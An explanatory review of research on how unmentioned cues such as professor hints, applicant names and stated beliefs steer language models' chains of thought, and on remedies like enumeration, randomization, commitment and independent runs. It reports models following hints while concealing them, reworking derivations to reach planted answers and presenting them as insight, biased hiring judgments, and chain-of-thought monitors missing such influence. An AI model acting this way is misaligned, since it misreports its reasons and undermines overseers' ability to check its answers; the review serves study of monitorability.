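# Constraining the Open Choices in AI Reasoning: Listed Alternatives, Outside Randomness, Advance Commitment and Independent Runs

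## How an unmentioned cue steers the open choices in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Researchers first prompted models to write one because it improved results, especially in mathematics, and developers now train models to produce long ones. A person, or another model acting as a monitor, can also check the text for errors, prejudice or bad intent before anyone acts on the answer. This check works only to the extent that the text includes whatever influenced the answer.

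Many steps in a chain of thought have one sensible continuation, such as multiplying seven by eight to get fifty-six. A choice point is a step where the task leaves two or more defensible continuations. For example, a model assessing a job applicant can focus on ten years of experience or on a missing certificate, and it can treat the experience as a strength or as a sign that the applicant will soon be bored. Each continuation, together with the reasoning that follows it, is a branch. The menu is the set of branches the model actually lists. It can be very short, since a model may take the first approach that comes up and never write down another.

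A cue that a model never mentions can determine which branch its reasoning takes. A cue is information that should not affect the answer but may, such as an applicant's gender, the user's political opinion or a hinted solution. A cue that changes the answer but does not appear in the written reasoning is an unstated influence. The reasoning can still be fluent and plausible at every step, so a reader has nothing obvious to object to.

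There are four main ways to keep a cue from steering a model's open choices. Enumeration requires the model to list alternatives and give reasons before it chooses. External randomization uses a random source outside the model to pick the branch. Commitment fixes the method, criteria or plan before the model sees the cue. Independent runs are separate instances that work on the same task without seeing one another's reasoning, so each can follow a different branch. A related method is the blinded copy, a fresh run of the same model on a version of the task without the cue. Much of the best evidence comes from AI agents that analyse data, where irrelevant wording can bias a result much as a hint biases an exam answer. Researchers can log these agents' choices and run every specification, meaning every complete path through the choices of an analysis.

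### A question with a professor's opinion attached

The standard cue in experiments is a hint on a multiple-choice question. Researchers take a question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", where (B) is wrong. They then compare how often the model answers (B) with and without that sentence. If a chain of thought reaches (B) after four paragraphs of chemistry and never mentions the professor, a reader can't tell from it that the hint affected the answer. This is a problem even if a professor's opinion counts as evidence and deferring to it is reasonable.

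The hint may fix the answer at the start, in which case the reasoning in those four paragraphs has no effect on it. Or the model may actually reason, with the hint slightly biasing each open choice, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back after a doubtful claim. Either way, the chain ends in a wrong answer and does not mention the hint, so a reader cannot tell from the text which of the two happened.

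Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, got further by cutting chains up and moving the pieces. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, and had it answer each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each one they picked out by hand a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then, for every sentence in that chain, they did the following:

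1. They cut the chain off after that sentence.
2. They pasted everything up to the cut into a new prompt, which held the same question and no hint.
3. They let the model carry on from there 100 times and counted how often it ended on the hinted answer.

The new prompt doesn't mention the professor, so any extra support for the hinted answer must come from the copied sentences. Suppose the model picks (B) 10% of the time on the plain question and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of a hinted chain. Those eight sentences then raise support for (B) by 20 percentage points. Repeating the measurement with more of the chain copied each time gives a curve of support against the number of sentences.

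The curves usually climbed gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The copied reasoning was also ordinary enough that the model, which no longer saw the hint, did not immediately change direction. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases a series of small decisions and the bias builds up along the chain. Self-correction also declined. The token "Wait", which models of this family tend to use when they start to recheck their reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

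This favours the view that the model really reasons, but with a bias. It does not rule out rationalization, and the researchers grant that a hint which encourages arguments for (B) produces something similar. Two features of the design limit the conclusions. The sample contains only chains from one model in which silent influence had already occurred, so it is evidence about how such influence works, not how common it is. Every curve also has to end high, because the last sentences of a chain make the answer nearly certain, so the informative part is the slow rise before them.

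Nudged chains are also hard to spot. In informal early tests, the same researchers showed hinted chains to other models and asked for the flaw in the logic. Weaker models consistently found none. Frontier models of mid-2025 still often agreed with the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer the question on its own. The researchers gave no rates, so this is little more than an anecdote. However, a crude classifier that only counted words could tell hinted from unhinted chains with 65 to 75% accuracy, and the researchers noted that words of doubt and backtracking were rarer in the hinted ones.

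A year later, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence on detection, using a different sort of cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, models discovered a user's leanings, for example from emails, before answering a question on a contested matter. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, then scored each transcript for how far the answer was tailored to the user. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen tailored transcript above an untailored one, so 0.5 is guessing. Adding the chain of thought to the question and answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.019, with no detectable gain when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning but did worse overall.

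### The same résumé under different names

Exam hints are artificial, so Macar and colleagues also looked at hiring. They had Qwen3-8B, another small open model, decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, using names that are stereotypically female or male and Black or White. They chose eight prompts on which the model wavered (it answered yes 46.3% of the time on average) and generated 500 chains for each résumé and name.

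To find out which remarks mattered, they restarted the model once from every sentence of every chain. They grouped similar sentences into clusters, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, and computed for each cluster C:

Effect(C) = average over sentences i in C of [ P(yes | chain up to sentence i) − P(yes | chain up to sentence i − 1) ]

Remarks that a previous post was more senior pushed the decision strongly against an interview, and facts unrelated to IT, such as fluency in Spanish, often did too. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for the Black woman's name than for the White man's, though the correlation was a modest 0.25. This matches the direction of bias earlier work had found in the decisions themselves. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of particular kinds of sentence accounted on average for 77.5% of the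 effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

The remark about seniority is a small example of an open choice. In related tests, the researchers found that the candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often the model called the person too senior for the role, and whether it then pointed out the value of seniority. A recruiter could defend either remark for any of the candidates, so the model doesn't need to mention the name, and according to the researchers it virtually never does.

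### How often current models mention the hint

In 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the exercise on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models least often acknowledged a false claim that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation (35.5%), and most often acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorized access (79.4%).

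DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double the older figure for the same model. Young worded the hints more explicitly, which may account for some of the gap, and differences in grading may well explain the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 53.9% of the chains counted as acknowledging the professor hint, compared with 97.3% under a second classifier. The second classifier began with a keyword search and accepted any mention of a professor having said something, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Most likely, nearly all the chains mention the professor, but only about half acknowledge that the hint affected the answer.

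A chain of thought can mention a cue without admitting that the cue was used, so Gema and colleagues counted an answer as openly tailored only if the chain recorded a decision to suit the user's preference. All 15 open-weight models in their study recorded that decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it outright. They also recorded it less often when a tool returned the preference than when identical text appeared in the user's message. This makes agents harder to monitor, because they get much of their information about a user from tools, stored notes and retrieved documents. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user message on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed because the models became less open about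 using preferences from the user's message.

The most recent figures for closed models come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They planted a wrong answer in a metadata tag around graduate-level science questions, using only questions that the model being tested could answer correctly. They measured how often the model took the planted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that option with no hint present. The difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was only middling in concealment, while GPT-5.5 followed it moderately often and concealed it the most. The makers of the leading closed models generally release only a summary of the reasoning, so some mentions of the hint may have been lost in the summary.

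People who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the cue acknowledged. Using a keyword count, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers that followed.

### Menu, pick and execution

The transplant shows influence accumulating, but it does not separate the ways in which a cue can enter. A starting point for doing so is the decomposition that Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use. With Q for the question, R for the written reasoning, A for the answer and B for what the model already believes, they write:

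P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) · P(A | Q, R, B)

A model's prior beliefs can skew both its reasoning and how it turns the finished reasoning into an answer. Wan and colleagues approximated belief by the probability a model gives each option when it answers without a chain of thought, and found signs of both effects in models with seven to eight billion parameters. When its belief was strong, the model they examined most closely wrote shorter chains, was more likely to argue for the option it already favoured, and spent less of its text rejecting the others. These are correlations, but they are consistent with confirmation bias.

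Now put a cue c in the place of the belief, and split the reasoning at a choice point into the menu M and the branch b. The result is a finer formula, which goes a step beyond the one in their paper:

P(a | q, c) = Σ over M and b of P(M | q, c) · P(b | M, q, c) · P(a | b, M, q, c)

This formula is just the law of total probability, and it assumes nothing about how the model works internally. In a chain with many choice points, the formula applies again at each one, with the text written so far added to the question q. It is useful because it identifies three separate places to look for the cue.

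P(M | q, c) is the probability that a chain of thought considers the set of approaches M, given the question q and the cue c. A cue can keep the chain from considering an approach at all. This is easiest to picture in tasks without listed options, such as those in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), where the prompt asks for a program and leaves the choice of code library to the model. If the chain considers only one library, it never compares that library with the alternatives.

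P(b | M, q, c) is the probability that the model picks b from the listed alternatives, and the cue influences which one it picks. A reader can see which alternatives the model rejected, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its choice.

P(a | b, M, q, c) covers how the model carries out the branch and draws an answer from it. Two runs can choose the same method and still reach different answers, because one of them rechecks an inconvenient result but accepts a convenient one. Dhoot and colleagues saw something close to this when comparing successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3. After the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer, and then presented the result as its own insight.

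The final answer may not depend on the written branch at all. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted a single step in chains that had led to correct answers and had the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The arithmetic errors were of a different type from the others, but the gradient held when they compared errors of the same type. So on easy tasks, the model's answer mostly doesn't depend on what the text contains, and cleaning up the branch does little to secure it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Macar and colleagues found in other scenarios that artificial edits like these can have less effect than sentences the model produces itself.

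An example with invented numbers shows how the factors multiply. Suppose one branch leads to the hinted answer. Without the cue, the model lists that branch half the time, picks it in 30% of those cases, and then reaches the hinted answer 70% of the time. The total is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 10.5%. If the cue adds ten points to each factor, the total becomes 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 19.2%, which is nearly double, although no single step looks very different. If an outside draw then holds the pick at 30%, as intended, the total falls to 14.4%, and almost half of the increase caused by the cue remains.

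Each of the four remedies has its own point of attack:

- Enumeration acts on P(M | q, c), by getting more branches onto the page.
- External randomization replaces P(b | M, q, c) with fixed odds that the cue cannot shift.
- Commitment settles the menu and the pick before c arrives, which frees P(M | q, c) and P(b | M, q, c) from c as far as the plan goes.
- Independent runs follow every listed branch and report every answer, so that P(b | M, q, c) no longer decides which one a reader gets to see.

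The factor P(a | b, M, q, c) is hard to control because a model that can see the cue while it works can still let the cue skew how it carries out the task. Using a copy of the model that can't see the cue removes c from all three factors, provided the task still makes sense without it.

### How much silent nudging matters

The researchers behind the transplant do not find their result especially alarming. They point out that models write down intermediate results because later steps use them. Repeating a hint, such as that a professor favours (B), is rarely useful in that way, so leaving it out need not be deception. They also see a limit to what silent influence can achieve. To favour a sentence because it serves a hidden end, the model has to recognise the connection within a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. Anything that takes longer to work out has to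 go into the text, where a monitor can read it. A model with bad aims could tilt its reasoning this way, but it would struggle to run an elaborate scheme.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the ceiling by disguising the planted answer as a puzzle, usually in modular arithmetic, that the model had to solve before it could follow the hint. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it dropped close to the no-hint baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hint often, but it almost always acknowledged doing so. These results from current models support the argument, but how much a model can work out in a single pass varies. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply long numbers, while for Opus 4.8 it added at most 0.12 to accuracy. The ceiling will presumably rise as models get better at working things out unaided. The experiment also couldn't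 separate two explanations: a model may have been unable to decode the puzzle silently, or it may have been less inclined to follow a hint once it had to reason about it.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the word "unfaithful". They argue that any explanation in words compresses a vast parallel computation, so a chain that leaves out a hint may just be incomplete. To test this, they sampled many chains per question and measured the chance that at least one of k chains that followed the hint would mention it. That chance should grow with k if compression causes the omissions, and stay flat if the model never reports the hint. With the professor hint, it rose to about 0.9 at k = 16 for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual markings, it barely changed as k grew.

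The distinction is fair, but the test is generous. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its chains would reach 0.89 at k = 16 if every question behaved alike, and people relying on an answer normally have one chain to read, not sixteen. There is less disagreement about the mechanism than the title suggests. Zaman and Srivastava also find that unmentioned hints can act through the written reasoning, as the transplant showed. The cue still steered the choice, whether its omission is called a lie or a gap.

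The limit on scheming also offers little reassurance when the influence is simple, because a model can respond to a name on a résumé or the politics in a user's emails without any hidden calculation. The transplant researchers warn that small nudges could have large effects over many decisions. They give the example of a model that advises a government and quietly favours conflict with other countries, by recommending a tariff in one case and a military exercise in another. In hiring, if a name changes the chance of an interview by five percentage points, nobody will notice the effect in a single application, but it will change about 500 outcomes over 10,000 applications.

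## Asking one model for several candidate answers or the case against its own

The easiest way to get a model to consider more answers is to ask. A prompt can tell the model to write several candidate answers, or to argue against its first answer, before it gives a final one. This happens within a single response, so it takes only a line of instruction and some extra text. The idea comes from psychology, where experimenters have tried it on people since the 1980s.

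### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test an impression of somebody's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, an instruction that gives people a goal but no method for reaching it.

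Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the strategy to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just seen. On their theory, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so listing reasons why it is wrong should bring other facts to mind. Experts in a real-world setting who listed arguments against the anchor were less affected by it. Unlike someone dealing with an unstated influence, however, these participants knew which number to argue against.

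Asking for more alternatives can also increase bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look more predictable once it is known. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten consistently increased it. Listing ten felt difficult, and people presumably took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found the same effect when people listed twelve alternatives to the result of a football game or of the 2000 US presidential election. The effect disappeared when they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

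Intelligence agencies recommend a more elaborate procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them in a matrix. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task about the probability of rival hypotheses. Analysts who used it were less likely to consider the relevant base rates, or how common each possibility was to begin with. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had earlier reported on the same experiment in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They found that the probabilities given by analysts using the method were also less coherent and marginally less accurate than those of colleagues without the training. The sample was small and there was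 only one task, but an orderly list of alternatives clearly does not guarantee a better judgment.

### Five estimates in one response

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is the most detailed test on language models. Its basic comparison is between a prompt that asks for one number and a prompt that asks for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thinks it is. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average is the final answer. Jhang ran this comparison on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction error (rating "a truck driver and a birdwatcher" as more probable than "a truck driver") and the pull of a default option. The six setups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

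Jhang preregistered 45 tests, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction. Many of the 45, including at least six of those eleven, measured biases in ordinary single answers, so 11 out of 45 is not a success rate for listing. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had declared meaningful, and in that case listing made the answers worse. When told that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, gpt-oss-120b should have answered close to 100%, but it fell short by 10.7 percentage points more when it gave five estimates than when it gave one. Part of the reason may be that a spread of estimates near the top of a scale can only lower the average, though the same format reduced Sonnet's error by 4.2 points.

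The anchoring results were also mixed, though they are descriptive only. Jhang showed the models numbers supposedly from an unrelated random generator and measured how far their estimates moved with those numbers, on an index from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Asking for five estimates instead of a single answer reduced the index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

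A later preregistered experiment tested the candidates and the weights separately. Four models, including Qwen3-8B and Nemotron 3.5 Super, answered two types of problem under four prompts. The first type required combining a base rate with new evidence. The second required averaging across two groups, which were described either by their success rates or by the equivalent failure rates, a difference in wording that should not affect the answer. The figures are average errors in percentage points, and the last column gives the gap between the answers to the two wordings.

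| What the prompt asked for | Error with base rates | Error on group averages | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| The arithmetic, then a number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Candidates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Candidates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised all three error measures, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points, compared with asking for candidates alone. The request evidently changed which candidates the models wrote, since the errors changed by less than a tenth of a point when Jhang averaged the same candidates equally instead of by weight.

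The last column shows the best result for enumeration in the study. The wording is a cue in the sense used here, and a plain list of candidates nearly eliminated its effect. But writing out the arithmetic eliminated it completely and also reduced the error with base rates, which the list increased. These problems have one correct answer that a model can calculate, so there is little to gain from considering others. They provide less evidence about open choices, which no calculation can settle.

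The direction of this study's main findings is worth taking seriously, but the exact sizes need replication. The study was preregistered, its materials are public, and its finding that listing has no uniform benefit recurs across several tasks and models. But it is a single-author preprint, Jhang wrote many of the scenarios, and the experiment with weights used only 12 base-rate scenarios and 8 pairs of framed questions per model. The increase of 3.88 points has an interval from 0.3 to 9.5. One of Jhang's pilot results also shows how unreliable small samples can be. On four problems, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 10.9 points with a single answer to 19.3 with an unordered list, and fell to 7.3 when it wrote its best guess before the list. In the preregistered follow-up on four other models, putting the best guess first changed the error by only 0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from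 zero.

### Why the candidates are not independent

Asking for five estimates resembles asking five people, and averaging the guesses of a crowd often works well because individual errors cancel. The resemblance is misleading. A language model writes a response one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. With q for the question, c for the cue and y₁ to y₅ for the candidates, the probability of the list is:

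P(y₁, …, y₅ | q, c) = P(y₁ | q, c) · P(y₂ | q, c, y₁) · … · P(y₅ | q, c, y₁, …, y₄)

Every factor includes the cue c and the earlier candidates. Separate runs would remove the earlier candidates from the formula, but not c.

The two dependences do different damage. If each candidate has an error variance of σ² and any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of five is:

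σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / 5]

Averaging five uncorrelated estimates would cut the variance to a fifth of that of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, a number chosen only for illustration, 84% of the variance remains. Averaging cannot reduce the shift that the cue adds in one direction. If a hint raises every candidate by ten points, the average also rises by ten points, however many candidates the model writes.

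One of Jhang's recorded answers shows what such a list can look like. The prompt described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When asked for five in a separate call, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. This is only one example, but the five numbers look like a single estimate with a margin around it. A reader who took them for five considered views would overestimate how much the model had explored.

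An early candidate biased by a cue can also pass that bias on to later ones, even without the cue. In the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues, reasoning written under a hint still pushed the model towards the hinted answer after the hint was removed. The model similarly has the first candidate in its context when it writes the second.

Sometimes the model does not produce the list. In another of Jhang's experiments, a prompt requested five candidates, but Nemotron 3.5 Super collapsed its answer into a single line in 55 of 70 responses. Asking for a point estimate first and then five candidates in ascending order cut this to 5 of 70. This fixed the format but does not show that the model's judgment improved.

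### Arguing for each option separately

An earlier method addressed the dependence between candidates by splitting up the reasoning. *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 8B, which favours certain letters in multiple-choice tests. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, the model chose C nearly every time and never chose D, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly over A, B, C and D.

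Their remedy, called APriCoT, gives each option its own reasoning. For each of the four options in turn, the procedure is:

1. The prompt shows the question with all its options and asks the model to evaluate that one option step by step.
2. The model writes up to 100 tokens of reasoning.
3. The prompt then asks whether the model believes this option is the most correct, and the researchers record the probability of "Yes".

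They repeated this ten times per option and chose the option with the highest average. Accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 38.0% without reasoning and 35.6% with ordinary reasoning. The model's general tendency to produce each letter, measured on a template with no real question, accounted for 93% of the variance in its choices under ordinary reasoning and 35% under APriCoT. That tendency accounted for 8% of the variance in the correct answers, so APriCoT removed much of the distortion but not all of it.

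Moore and colleagues interpret the failure of ordinary reasoning as a kind of confirmation bias, in which the model settles on an option early and then generates reasons for it. That may be right, but they don't explain why the model, under ordinary reasoning, tended to choose the letters it was *least* likely to produce on the empty template. They also tested only one small model and cut its reasoning very short.

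The method has two further limits in dealing with an unstated influence. It needs a ready-made list of options, so it can't supply an approach that nobody has thought of. Every run also sees the full question, so if the question includes a professor's opinion in favour of (B), the arguments for all four options are written with that opinion in view. The method also takes more compute, because it generates forty pieces of reasoning per question instead of ten.

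Separate calls may not be worth the money either. Jhang compared estimating three exhaustive options in one call with estimating each option in its own call, and rescaled the estimates in both cases. Neither error nor accuracy differed reliably between the two methods.

### Putting related decisions side by side

Dependence between answers can be useful, because a model that answers related questions together can detect conflicts between its answers. In the conjunction tests, Jhang asked for the probabilities of related statements either in separate calls or in a single call. Using a single call reduced the excess probability given to the combined statement by 2.3 to 3.4 points in four setups, all below the five points that Jhang had set as the smallest worthwhile improvement.

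Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tried something similar by telling models about a made-up experiment in which people had accepted or rejected bets on a coin. Each bet won $6 on tails and lost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version, most people avoided losses, rejecting even a bet that risked $5 to win $6. In the other, most people accepted that bet. The models then decided on the same six bets, and they copied whichever group they had read about. The group's size, either 43 or 10,583 people, made almost no difference.

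Next, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a model from 2024) decide on all the bets at once instead of one after another. This method, called joint evaluation, also helps people because it lets them compare similar decisions. The crowd's influence now showed only on the bet that risked $6 to win $6, and no longer on the bets where either accepting or rejecting cost money on average.

The even bet is the only one of the six that leaves the choice open, because accepting and rejecting have the same expected value. Comparison helped on the bets that arithmetic could settle, but the cue still influenced the answer on the even bet. The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is thin because the test is a brief follow-up on one older model. The paper also calls the test a rerun of its second study, although the bets belong to the third.

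### Longer reasoning and restated anchors

A reasoning model might make special instructions unnecessary, if more room to think led it to raise the alternatives on its own. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring and framing. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with a biasing detail. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times, and the reasoning models did so under limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens, for 12,350 calls in all. The bias score was the shift between the two versions as a share of the answer scale:

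s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen with and without the biasing detail, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the usual human direction.

The limits did not reliably determine how much the models thought. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under every positive limit, while DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest one. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model used. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, and reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose thinking grew substantially with the limit, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest setting, so the results do not cover models that deliberate for much longer.

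Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better. When Kraishan added this one-line instruction to the anchoring scenarios, anchoring fell on all five, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect. With just five scenarios, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), and anchoring rose in one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3. The instruction can be written without knowing which number is the anchor, which is a practical advantage.

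Earlier work was more favourable to reasoning. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found anchoring on 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest rates among eleven models. But GPT-4o, which does not produce a long chain of thought, had a rate of 27%, and the highest rates came from very small models. Differences in size and training may therefore explain much of the reasoning models' advantage. Kraishan's comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning for Claude and GPT-5.1, because the same model answered with thinking switched on and off.

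Huang and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce anchoring in two small models. Giving the model another turn to improve its answer increased the share of anchored questions from 35% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B. Evidently, reconsidering an answer does not help much if the anchor is still in the prompt. Asking the model to set a standard for its thinking before answering reduced the share to 25% for Llama but had no effect for Qwen.

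### Reasons for whatever the cue favours

The drawbacks of these methods are fairly easy to measure. Five estimates take more tokens than one, APriCoT quadruples the reasoning, and in Jhang's base-rate problems the average error rose from about 5 points to 8 with a list and to over 10 with a weighted list. A developer can run similar comparisons on their own task to decide whether to keep the prompt, but cannot learn from them whether the reasons a model gives for its final choice are the ones that determined it.

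In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that both had the same value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone would take the larger amount, so these choices don't show which currency people like. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits in their own decisions. GPT-4o openly justified following the cue in every response, but its reason, that the choices showed people preferred Tenits, was false.

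When a choice is open, the reason a model gives can be true even if something else influenced the choice. Suppose a model has to list the case for and against interviewing an applicant. It can fairly write that ten years of experience is a strength and that the applicant may soon be bored. If the name on the résumé then affects which remark gets more weight, the list looks balanced and the conclusion follows from it. The model has listed both branches as instructed, but P(b | M, q, c), the probability of picking a given branch from the menu, still depends on the name.

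Asking a model to argue against its first answer has the same problem. The experts in Mussweiler and colleagues' study could argue against the anchor because they knew what it was. A model told to attack its own answer will find objections, but the cue that influenced the answer may also lead it to judge them weak. To detect that, someone has to vary the cue and see whether the verdict changes, for instance by giving the task to a copy of the model that doesn't see it. Listing alternatives is more reliable when a person can carry out each one and compare the results, as with the logged choices of data-analysis agents.

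## Logging a hundred analyses before reporting one

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested enumeration on AI agents that analyse data, and required far more alternatives than a request for five estimates does. Each agent fitted 100 statistical analyses to the same data, recording its code, results and reasons as it went, before choosing one analysis to report. Agents working on the same question differed only in one paragraph of instructions, which stated a belief about the answer. Agents given opposite beliefs did not report similar results, so writing down and justifying many alternatives was not enough to cancel the cue.

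### Opposite beliefs about the same data

The experiment covered four questions on which researchers have published conflicting answers.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International survey of about 152,000 people, 1985 to 2016 | For or against immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health survey of adults, 2013 to 2023 | Coffee is good or bad for health |
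| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | US survey of about 51,000 high school students, 2019 to 2023 | Believer or sceptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a public microbiome project | Believer or sceptic |

The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and execute programs, on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miao and colleagues gave each belief to 20 agents, which makes 160 agents over the four questions. The procedure was the same for all of them:

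1. The agent receives its belief, the data and the question, with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously using its best statistical judgment.
2. It designs and fits ten analyses. The prompt tells it to vary the outcome, the measure of the supposed cause, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the control variables.
3. It explains what it would change and why, then fits ten more, and repeats this until it has completed ten rounds. It can see all its earlier results throughout.
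4. It picks one of the 100 analyses as its main finding.
5. A second agent repairs any faulty statistical inference in that analysis, and a reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passes or fails the revised version.

The agents were never asked for a particular result, but the belief they were given was still a strong cue, at least on immigration. There, the paragraph stating the belief also included an instruction to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible. Every round then opened with an instruction to recall their perspective. A belief presented this way is much harder to ignore than a professor's opinion attached to an exam question.

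On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with human researchers. In an earlier study by George Borjas and Nate Breznau, 42 research teams with a stated view on immigration analysed the same survey to estimate how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that support rises, while teams opposed to it tended to find that support falls. Their average estimates differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support. Among the agents whose analyses passed review, the gap was 0.020 in the same direction, about 72% of the human gap. On the other three questions, the agents' results also differed in line with their beliefs.

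The agents' results differed far more in apparent certainty than the human teams' did. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error. It measures how far the estimate is from zero relative to sampling noise, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as statistically significant. The average Z-statistics of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader would therefore have seen two sets of reports that contradicted each other but both looked well supported.

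Miao and colleagues tested whether the data were responsible for the divergence by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposite beliefs still diverged by 0.008, two-fifths of the original gap, which must have come from how they chose among chance patterns. The rest may depend on real associations in the survey, which point in different directions depending on how an analyst measures immigration and so give an agent more to choose from.

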